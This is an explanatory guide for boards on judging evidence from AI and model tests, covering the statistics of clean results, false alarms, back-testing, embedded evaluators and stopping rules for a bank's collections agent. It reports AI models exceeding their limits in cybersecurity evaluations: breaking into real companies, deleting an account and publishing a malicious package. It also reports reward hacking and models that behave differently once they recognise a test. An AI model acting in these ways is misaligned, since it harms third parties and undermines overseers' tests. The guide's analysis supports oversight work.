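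Language models can make the same mistake as the game agent. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. Although every question was labelled correctly, the model learned to choose by position. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which language models saw a few examples whose answer was always A. The models then wrote reasoning in favour of A without mentioning the pattern, and their accuracy fell by up to 36%.

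Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built a more extreme case. They taught a small language model two behaviours, which were answering questions labelled A while refusing those labelled B, and the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on identical questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. In another version, the labels were years. Further training on questions labelled 2026 improved the answers to those questions but not to questions labelled 2027, so regular retraining would not have prepared the model for the following year.

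The researchers planted these behaviours themselves, so their experiment shows that such failures are possible, not that they are common. It also shows that training can make a system worse outside the training cases even as every score on those cases improves.

### Tests that resemble real use

A language model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. One response is to make the test as much like real use as possible. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They counted various kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and compared the counts with what happened in use after OpenAI released the model.

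Among kinds of banned content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, were right 54% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same was about as accurate overall as using the method, partly because many rates hardly changed.

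Williams and colleagues made their largest error for GPT-5.4 when predicting a form of reward hacking they call calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The test conversations were realistic, but the software around the model, including its tools, did not behave exactly as it did in the live product. The researchers calculate that with a perfect copy of the live environment, their largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. When a vendor presents a realistic test, a director should therefore ask how closely both the questions and the tools matched those in live use.

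The study left out ChatGPT's business accounts and customers who build their own products on the models, so it is weaker evidence of how the models behave when a bank uses them. But a bank could apply the method to its own past conversations before it accepts an update.

Developers can also look for signs that a model has recognised a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam, a language model, mentioned being tested during safety tests and during live use. The rates were similar except in tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, where the developers expected a difference. They caution that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

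### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought homes directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. The business depended on forecasts, because Zillow had to decide what to pay for a home before it knew what a buyer would pay months later.

House prices rose sharply during the pandemic. In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reports that Zillow stopped signing contracts for new purchases in October, citing a backlog of renovations and limited capacity. On 2 November it announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut a quarter of its staff.

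Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the homes it had bought in one quarter by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. The write-down comes to about $31,000 for each home bought in the first of those quarters. Zillow was then offering about 7,000 homes to investors for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so an average pricing error of around 8% would have been enough to cause the write-down.

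Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices, which he said "far exceeds what we anticipated". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) described a company that had misread an overheated market and overpaid. Zillow's shortage of capacity may have made forecasting harder, because it had to predict prices further ahead for homes that waited longer for renovation. In a statement quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, Zillow also argued that the business would be consistently profitable only at a very large scale, which would need too much capital and bring too little return. If that is right, a better forecasting model might not have saved the business.

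Another explanation is that a buyer's offers are accepted most often when its model overestimates. Suppose every home is worth $400,000, and the buyer offers whatever its model estimates, which is $20,000 too high for half the homes and $20,000 too low for the rest. The model's average error is zero, but owners who know what their homes are worth will refuse $380,000 and accept $420,000, so the buyer overpays by $20,000 on every home it buys. In practice some owners accept a low price for a quick sale, which weakens the effect.

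A test on all homes sold in a city would miss this, because the model's errors affect which homes the company buys, so the company creates the distribution shift by using the model. This effect would have been present in earlier quarters too, so it can't by itself explain the timing of the losses. All of these causes could have operated together. A director could have asked for the model's errors on the homes Zillow bought, separately from its errors on homes whose owners had rejected Zillow's offer.

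### Cybersecurity tests on the real internet

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 began with a wrong assumption about the test. The company was measuring how well its Claude models could attack computer systems, and in each exercise a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The models ran without the usual safeguards against misuse because the purpose was to measure what they could do.

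One model, Claude Opus 4.7, could not solve its exercise and found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target. It broke in, downloaded user records and deleted an account. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one system to get into a security company's database.

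Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which had believed what they were told. In September it withdrew much of that explanation, after its researchers replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Making the setting look more real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had already recognised that its target was real, and it acted against the target in about 69% of replays of the original situation. Adding evidence that the company was genuine barely changed that rate (67%), but a notice forbidding access cut it to 23% and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on.

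Anthropic found no single cause, but one explanation it suggests is similar to the coin example. Many of its training exercises are simulations, so models may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure, which would usually have been correct in training.

Its tests before release had not predicted any of this. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise in which some signs suggested a simulation, others suggested real systems, and no permitted solution existed. Anthropic has since built such exercises, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In all the harmful runs, the model had concluded that the situation was at least partly fake. Because that conclusion was correct, it is hard to know how the newer models would act against real systems.

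A sealed environment would not have prevented every incident of this kind either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there.

Anthropic is describing its own failures, and METR agreed to investigate them independently. The earliest of the three incidents in the July report dates from April, but Anthropic found all three only in late July, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar case. A fourth, from January, came to light in August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing. The software repository responded fastest. Its automatic security checks removed the malicious package in less than an hour.

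### Questions about the conditions of a test

*Which conditions were absent from testing?* The developers should be able to list them. For the loan model, the list might include recessions, self-employed applicants and loans above $50,000. Directors can add to it from their knowledge of the business. They should also ask what never varied in the training cases and, for an agent, who checked that the test environment was cut off from live systems, and how.

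A new version from the vendor would void the test results, and so would a new group of customers or permission for a drafting system to send its own letters. Changes outside the firm matter too. If the test data covered interest rates between 2% and 5%, the results are doubtful at 7%. Management should list these changes before approval, when nobody yet has a reason to argue that a particular one doesn't count.

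*Who would notice?* The answer should name a person and the information they would see. "The system would alert us" is adequate only if someone has tested the alert by deliberately introducing a fault. Customers can't be relied on to report errors, because an applicant the model wrongly refuses seldom learns that the refusal was a mistake.

Managers should estimate how long a failure would take to detect and how much harm it could do in that time. Zillow was buying more than 3,200 homes a month in the third quarter, so a pricing error that took a month to find would have affected all of that month's purchases. A bank that must wait three years to learn how its loans turn out needs to either track an earlier sign, such as missed first payments, or make fewer loans until the results arrive.

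## Reading a test report

Directors usually see only a line in a board paper, such as "no failures in 300 trials", and the conclusion management draws from it. A few short calculations show whether the result supports the conclusion. Directors then need to know who ran the test and what the summary left out.

### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose testers put 300 questions to a bank's chat assistant and find no false statements. The assistant may still make some. If it answered 1% of questions falsely, it would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of answering all 300 correctly. If it answered 2% falsely, the chance would be about 0.2%.

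Statisticians often draw the line at 5%. The 95% upper bound is the highest failure rate, p, at which a clean result would still have a 5% chance. For n trials, it solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the answer is close to 3/n.

| Trials, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10,000 |
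| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Whether 300 trials are enough depends on the harm. A bank might tolerate 1,000 wrong answers about branch opening hours, but not 1,000 payments to the wrong account. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million uses would take 3 million trials without one, more than most firms could run.

One failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%, a smaller change than people expect. A board that is reassured by no failures but alarmed by one is reacting to a small difference in the evidence.

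The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the testers wrote 30 questions and rephrased each ten ways, the assistant may get all ten versions right or wrong together, so the true bound could be nearer 10% than 1%. If staff wrote the questions and customers ask different ones, the bound applies only to the staff's questions. The rule also assumes that the testers notice every failure. If they catch only half the false statements, the bound doubles to 6/n.

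The same arithmetic applies to published comparisons. A model that never cheated in 125 runs, the minimum in Gray Swan's cheating tracker, could still have a cheating rate of 2.4%. The rate could be even higher because some of the runs are repeats.

### Why most alarms can be false

When a system is used to detect something rare, most of its alarms may be false even if its accuracy seems good. The share of alarms that are false depends as much on the base rate (how common the thing is among the cases the system checks) as on the system's accuracy.

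One example is the sepsis model that Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released in 2018. It warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported accuracy figures between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found a figure of 0.63. The researchers called this "substantially worse" than Epic's result, as quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

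These figures are areas under a curve, a common measure of how well a model ranks cases. An area of 0.63 means that if someone picks one patient with sepsis and one without at random, the model gives the first a higher score 63% of the time. A coin toss would score 0.5. The study's other figures, not the area, show how many alerts nurses would receive and how many would be right.

Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. The 843 cases it caught made up 12% of the flagged stays, so about seven in eight flags were false alarms.

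| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flagged the stay | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Model did not flag it | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 17% of the stays without sepsis. That rate mattered more because stays without sepsis outnumbered stays with it by 14 to 1. If half of the stays had involved sepsis, the same detection and false alarm rates would have made 66% of the alerts correct.

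The table also shows why a director should distrust "percent accurate" as a measure for rare events. The model was right about 80% of the stays, but a model that never flagged anybody would have been right about 93% while missing every event.

A correct alert has little value if the doctor already knows what it reports. Of the patients the model correctly flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so about one in 38 flagged stays involved a patient whose treatment might have improved.

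Epic's figures were not dishonest. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted Epic's analysis but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Billing codes are another convenient proxy. The first version of the model also used antibiotic orders as an input, and doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection.

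One hospital's result also may not hold at another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model found areas under the curve from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients.

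Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. This version uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). The areas under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and this time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were broadly accurate. When the researchers set the alert level to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version.

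The second version is clearly better, but most of its alerts are still false. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version, and their directors should ask why.

### Comparing forecasts with results

A test done before a model is approved becomes less informative as conditions change. Back-testing compares a model's past forecasts with what happened, so it can continue for as long as the model is in use. Banks have done this for decades with value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss that a trading portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. If a bank's 99% daily value-at-risk is $10 million, it expects to lose more than that on one day in 100, or about 2.5 times in 250 trading days. Banks call these losses exceptions.

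The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, sorts models into three zones by their number of exceptions. The last two columns of this table give the chance that a model falls in each zone if the exceptions are independent.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Sound model (exceptions on 1% of days) | Faulty model (exceptions on 2% of days) |
|---|---|---|---|
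| Green | 0 to 4 | 89% | 44% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 11% | 53% |
| Red | 10 or more | Under 0.1% | 3% |

In the yellow zone, a bank will usually have to hold more capital. In the red zone, supervisors presume that the model is wrong.

A sound model lands in yellow about one year in nine, so five exceptions justify an investigation but don't prove a fault. Green is weaker reassurance than it looks, because a model that produces twice as many exceptions as it should will still be green 44% of the time. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation warned in its version of SR 11-7 that statistical tests often cannot clearly reject a false hypothesis or accept a true one, and advised banks to use several tests.

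The count also doesn't reflect the size or timing of the losses. An exception of $11 million counts the same as one of $500 million. Five exceptions in a week are more worrying than five spread over a year, because they suggest the model responds too slowly when markets change.

The same method works for the loan model. If it predicts a 20% chance of default for each of 200 loans, the bank should expect 40 defaults. If the model is right and the loans default independently, the number will fall between 29 and 51 about 95% of the time, so 45 defaults would be unremarkable and 60 would need an explanation. Borrowers tend to default together in a recession, which makes the real range wider. Management should write down the range before the results arrive, because it is easy to explain away 60 defaults afterwards.

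### Who chose the test, and what they left out

The company that wants approval often chooses the test. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU and California call for assessments of the most serious AI risks but largely leave the methods open. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. Readers therefore learn little about how hard the test was from a statement that an assessment "met regulatory requirements".

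A firm can unintentionally choose a poor test. METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report from February and found the conclusion inadequately supported, partly because of the size and framing of a staff survey. A director needs no technical knowledge to ask how many people answered a survey and exactly what they were asked.

A good test can also lose its value if its questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data, because the model can then repeat answers it has already seen. This is called test contamination. It often happens by accident, because developers collect training text from the internet, where people post test questions. To check for it, a vendor can search its training data for the questions, or a buyer can test the model on new ones. If a model scores 92% on a published test and 81% on 500 new questions of similar difficulty, chance is very unlikely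 to explain the gap, and the lower score is the better guide to how the model will perform in use.

The score also depends on which cases the testers excluded. In the 2026 sepsis study, the researchers followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of the start of their evaluation and had no blood count by then. At the Michigan hospital, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. Catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all sepsis cases there. Wong and colleagues report the exclusion, but a sales presentation could quote the 60% without mentioning it.

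Directors should also ask what the testers counted. At Oregon Health & Science University, 26% of the second version's alerts were right when each patient visit was counted once. But the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and when the researchers checked each high score against the next four hours, only 2% were right. Both figures are correct, but the first suits a hospital that wants to know which patients to watch, while the second is closer to what a nurse sees if the software repeats its alerts.

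An AI developer's test report may omit a whole period of a model's development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do the earlier testing itself, but the timing of the problem supports the argument. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports from joint work with OpenAI.

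### How caveats disappear on the way up

Suppose the bank's validator writes, "We found no false statements in 300 English questions written by staff. We could not score another 14." In the risk committee's summary, this becomes "No false statements in 300 test questions." In the board paper, it becomes "Testing found no accuracy problems." Nobody lied, but each writer cut conditions that looked like details to shorten the text for a busier reader. The board paper therefore omits the number of questions, which the board needs for the 3/n rule, and the fact that nobody tested other languages.

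Thresholds make this worse, because they turn an uncertain estimate into a yes or a no. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

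The public wording matched the central estimate but did not show that the estimate was almost at the threshold. This closeness affected the conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

A board can prevent some of this by requiring every test result in its papers to include the number of trials, a range and a list of what the testers excluded. The validator should approve the final wording, and the validator's original paragraph can go in an appendix. In the Robodebt case, such a paragraph would have shown the cabinet committee that the scheme relied on averaging.

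### Validators, vendors and outside evaluators

A firm's own validators know the business and can test a system on its real customers, but they may not be able to see how a vendor trained it, and they work for the organisation that wants to use it. The vendor knows far more about the model, but APRA found that boards rely too much on vendors' presentations. Vendor evidence is most useful for things the buyer cannot check, such as whether test questions were in the training data. The buyer should repeat any of the vendor's tests that it can.

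Outside evaluators do not answer to the developer, but some need its cooperation. The Michigan researchers could test Epic's model with only their hospital's records and the model's scores, so they did not need Epic's help. For the most advanced AI models, much of the evidence is inside the company, so the value of an outside evaluation depends partly on what the developer lets evaluators see and publish.

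In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people. Сизов's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) describes the terms in more detail and mentions Anthropic's comparison with the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks.

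OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each organisation has its own terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its arrangement, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
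|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | A few models, selected tests and records, for six weeks; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months |
| Redaction | Only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
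| Publication | Anthropic has no veto; METR may say whether it thinks a redaction is justified | Results on released models only; Transluce may say if restrictions affected its conclusions | Two reports; Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what staff tell it |

Anthropic's terms are more generous on paper. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators employee-level access in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agrees but still welcomes the programme because OpenAI offered it voluntarily. The programme also improves on at least one earlier arrangement, under which, according to METR, OpenAI would have had the legal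 right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat that evaluation as formal oversight.

Six weeks is short for an assessment. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

Under Transluce's terms, the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings without redactions. This is especially useful to directors because the committee's members will be able to compare the published conclusions with the evidence behind them, which nobody outside the company can do.

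This proved important in November, when METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For that assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider right than the October terms describe. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

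A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the missing material could help other AI developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the evidence, but not to keep it from Parliament, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

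## Turning answers into limits and stopping rules

After reading the evidence on an AI system, directors must decide whether to approve it, approve it for a narrower use, release it in stages, ask for more evidence or refuse it. A hypothetical case shows how a board might choose, and how it can word the decision so that a breach is easy to see.

A bank proposes an AI agent to contact borrowers who have fallen behind on their loans. It would make about 400,000 contacts a year, sending messages, reading replies and agreeing repayment plans. Its developers tuned it to increase the money recovered within 30 days. They tested it on 2,000 cases and found no serious conduct breaches, such as threats, false statements about a debt, or pressure on someone who has said they are seriously ill. The board paper recommends approval.

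### How much the clean test supports

By the 3/n rule, 2,000 clean cases are compatible with a breach rate of up to 0.15%, or 600 breaches in 400,000 contacts.

Whether 600 is too many depends on the board's risk appetite, so directors have to set a limit. They learn that the bank's own collectors committed about 60 serious breaches last year over a similar number of contacts. They want the agent to do clearly better, so they decide to tolerate 40, or one in every 10,000 contacts. The bank would need about 30,000 cases without a serious breach to support that limit.

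Demanding a perfect record can fail an agent that is well within the board's tolerance. An agent with a true rate of one breach in 30,000 cases, or about 13 a year, would have a 63% chance of committing at least one breach in a 30,000-case test and failing. If the board instead allowed one breach in about 47,500 cases, the test would give the same assurance, and this agent's chance of passing would rise from 37% to 53%. The board must fix the number of cases and the number of allowed breaches before testing starts. Otherwise the team could keep adding cases after each failure until the result looked acceptable.

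### What the directors asked

The directors began with the objective. One asked whether the agent could score well while leaving the bank worse off, and the head of collections worked through an example. A borrower owes $1,200. If the agent presses her, she pays $300 today out of her rent money and nothing afterwards. If it offers a plan, she pays $100 a month for a year. The first approach scores $300 at 30 days and the second scores $100, although the second recovers four times as much over the year.

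The board then asked about optimization pressure. The developers had tried 40 versions and kept the one that recovered the most money, and the collections team's bonus also depended on recoveries. Nobody had read the highest-scoring conversations. The board had the bank's validators read the top 50 from the tuning runs. They found no serious breaches, but in 41 of the 50 the agent had asked for full payment and never mentioned instalments.

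The replies about carry-over were the least satisfactory. The test cases came from last year's conversations with English-speaking borrowers who were one to three months behind. The testers had left out people who disputed the debt or whom staff had marked as vulnerable, because a specialist team handled them. In use, the agent would contact everyone in arrears. When a director asked who would notice a problem, management said customers would complain. Complaints took about two months to reach the board, and the agent would make about 67,000 contacts in that time.

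### Five possible decisions

Unconditional approval makes sense when the tests cover the whole of the intended use, or when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. Neither is true of the arrears agent. The bank has a fifteenth of the clean cases it needs, and a borrower who has missed the rent because of a false threat cannot easily undo the harm.

A narrower approval suits a system with good evidence for some cases and none for others. Here the board could confine the agent to the kind of borrower in the test. This would keep it away from vulnerable people, but the evidence about everyone else would still come from the same 2,000 cases.

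Releasing a system in stages is useful when only live use can answer the remaining questions. The first stage must be small enough that the board can accept the worst result the evidence allows. At 24,000 contacts a year, a breach rate of 0.15% would mean 36 breaches, just inside the board's tolerance. Each stage can lead to the next by default, so the approval should lapse on a set date unless the board renews it.

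More evidence is worth demanding when the work of gathering it is small compared with the harm it might prevent. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each test conversation, 30,000 would take 2,500 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work. A bank that plans 400,000 contacts a year can staff that. But the new conversations must fill the gap in the evidence. The board would learn nothing about people who dispute their debts from another 28,000 conversations with the kind of borrower already tested.

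Refusal is right when the fault is too serious to correct or when even one failure would be intolerable. The Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 told banks to reject a model whose deficiencies were too severe to fix within its framework. If validators found significant but fixable deficiencies, banks were to keep the model out of use or allow it only under very tight constraints. Refusing the agent is not automatically the cautious choice, because the bank's collectors would go on committing about 60 serious breaches a year.

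The directors combined three of these options. They approved a small first stage for the borrowers in the test and demanded more evidence before any expansion. They also told management to replace the 30-day objective. Retuning for a new objective would produce a new version and void the 2,000 test cases, so the bank would pilot the version it had tested and save the large test for the version it hoped to expand.

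### The resolution

The board's resolution allowed the agent to contact English-speaking borrowers who were one to three months behind, had not disputed the debt and were not marked as vulnerable. The agent could make up to 2,000 contacts a month for six months, and staff would read every message before it went out. The resolution also set three limits.

| Measure | Limit | Who reports it | Deadline | What happens on a breach |
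|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious conduct breaches in the agent's drafts | Two in a month | Head of conduct | Same day | The agent stops, and staff take over until the board decides |
| Borrowers who fall behind again within 90 days, compared with a random group that staff handle alone | 3 percentage points more | Head of validation | Monthly | The agent takes no new borrowers, and management reports to the next board meeting |
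| Faulty drafts, planted by auditors, that reviewers miss | More than 2 in 20 | Head of internal audit | Monthly | The bank halves the number of contacts until reviewers pass a new check |

Each limit has a measure that the collections team is not rewarded on, a numerical threshold, an owner outside the team, a deadline and an action. A promise to "monitor conduct closely and respond appropriately" has none of these. The action matters most because, if the board doesn't set it in advance, people will have to choose it during a problem, when the team with the target has the most reason to argue for carrying on.

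Choosing how many breaches should stop the agent also takes some arithmetic. At the tolerated rate of one breach in 10,000, the agent would produce 0.2 breaches a month on average. The chance of at least one in any month would be 18%, so a rule that stopped the agent after a single breach would often stop an acceptable agent. The chance of two or more would be only 1.8%. If the true rate were 0.15%, the agent would produce three breaches a month on average, and the chance of two or more in the first month would be 80%. Two breaches in a month is therefore a good stopping point, though a single breach still calls for an investigation.

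The limit on repeat arrears also has to allow for chance. If each group contains 2,000 borrowers and about 30% fall behind again, gaps of up to 2.8 percentage points will be common even if the agent makes no difference. A limit of one point would often trigger by chance, and managers would learn to ignore it.

### Who may change a limit

Suppose that three months into the pilot, the head of collections proposes to reclassify false statements about credit records as minor breaches. The proposal may be reasonable, but it would lower the count without changing any messages, and the head of collections has a bonus that depends on keeping the agent running.

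The board should therefore decide on any change to the measure itself, including the definition of a breach, which cases reviewers leave out and how they draw a sample. It should hear from the measure's owner as well as the team that wants the change. For a few months after a change, the bank can report results under both definitions, so that directors can see how much of any improvement comes from the new wording.

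Changes that reduce risk don't need this procedure. Management should be free to lower the number of contacts or stop the agent at any time. Only the board should be able to raise the number or restart the agent after a breach.

The bank can build the ceiling of 2,000 contacts into the software, so that it holds message 2,001 until the following month. APRA found weaknesses in how firms controlled staff use of AI tools outside approved frameworks, because many relied on policy directions or checks after the fact rather than on technical restrictions.

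A stopping rule also requires someone to do the work once the system stops. APRA expects firms to have a credible fallback wherever AI supports critical operations, and it found that few had shown robust contingency plans or tested ways to replace an important AI supplier. During the pilot, the bank's collectors can easily take over the agent's 2,000 contacts a month. Two years after a full release, the bank may have no collectors left, and directors would hesitate to stop an agent that handles 33,000 contacts a month. The bank could remain able to stop the agent by retaining some trained staff and switching it off for a day each quarter.

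### Human review as a safeguard

The pilot depends on staff who read every message. At five minutes each, 2,000 messages a month take about 167 hours, roughly one full-time job. A full release would need about 20 people, which might cancel the savings that justified the agent. Management would then be tempted to give reviewers 30 seconds per message, and could still tell the board that a person approves every one.

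Reviewers also find it hard to keep looking for rare errors. If one draft in 10,000 contains a serious breach, a reviewer who reads 100 a day will see one about every five months. After weeks of acceptable drafts, people tend to trust the system and stop checking properly. This is called automation bias or over-reliance. It may be why doctors' choices barely corrected the health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, although the figures don't show whether the doctors deferred to the score or had other reasons.

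The bank can measure some of this by recording overrides, the cases in which staff change or reject the system's output. The Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 told banks to examine the reasons for overrides and track how well the overridden cases turned out. It said that a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved results, often meant the model needed revision. For example, if the bank's reviewers add an instalment plan to a third of the drafts, they are correcting by hand for a flaw in the 30-day objective.

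A low override rate is harder to interpret, because the agent may be very good or the reviewers may have stopped reading. The resolution therefore requires auditors to plant faulty drafts. If reviewers catch only 12 of 20, they probably miss a large share of real breaches too, and the upper bound on the breach rate after a month with no detected breaches rises from 3/n to about 5/n. Planted drafts have to look like real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the plants while still missing real breaches.

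Financial firms and their regulators have become more sceptical of human review. In February 2026, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that industry participants had warned the Bank of England that human review was breaking down as generative and agentic systems moved into core processes. In May, officials from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) also expressed doubts. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported their suggestion that it was more important for firms to retain overall accountability. These were officials' opinions, not study results, but the arithmetic of the arrears agent supports them.

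For the bank, overall accountability would mean that a named executive answers for the objective, the tests, the limits and the decision to stop. Without one, the blame for a bad message is likely to fall on the employee who approved it as one of 100 messages that day.

The FSB issued draft sound practices on AI for consultation in June 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft identifies six forms of human oversight. At one end of the range, a person approves every decision. In other forms, AI assists the overseer, or a person steps in only for exceptions. Firms should choose according to how important, risky, autonomous, complex and explainable each use is.

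Individual review can still add a great deal when there are few cases, each one matters, and the reviewer has the time and authority to disagree. APRA also expects human involvement in high-risk decisions. The bank could therefore have its specialist staff handle every vulnerable borrower, and rely on random samples and the stopping rule for routine reminders.

### AI developers' safety frameworks

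Companies that build the most advanced models write similar limits for themselves. These documents, usually called safety frameworks, describe how a company will identify and control catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Many contain thresholds, which are levels of model capability at which the company must have specified protections in place.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. Many frameworks used the phrase "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development,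 and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

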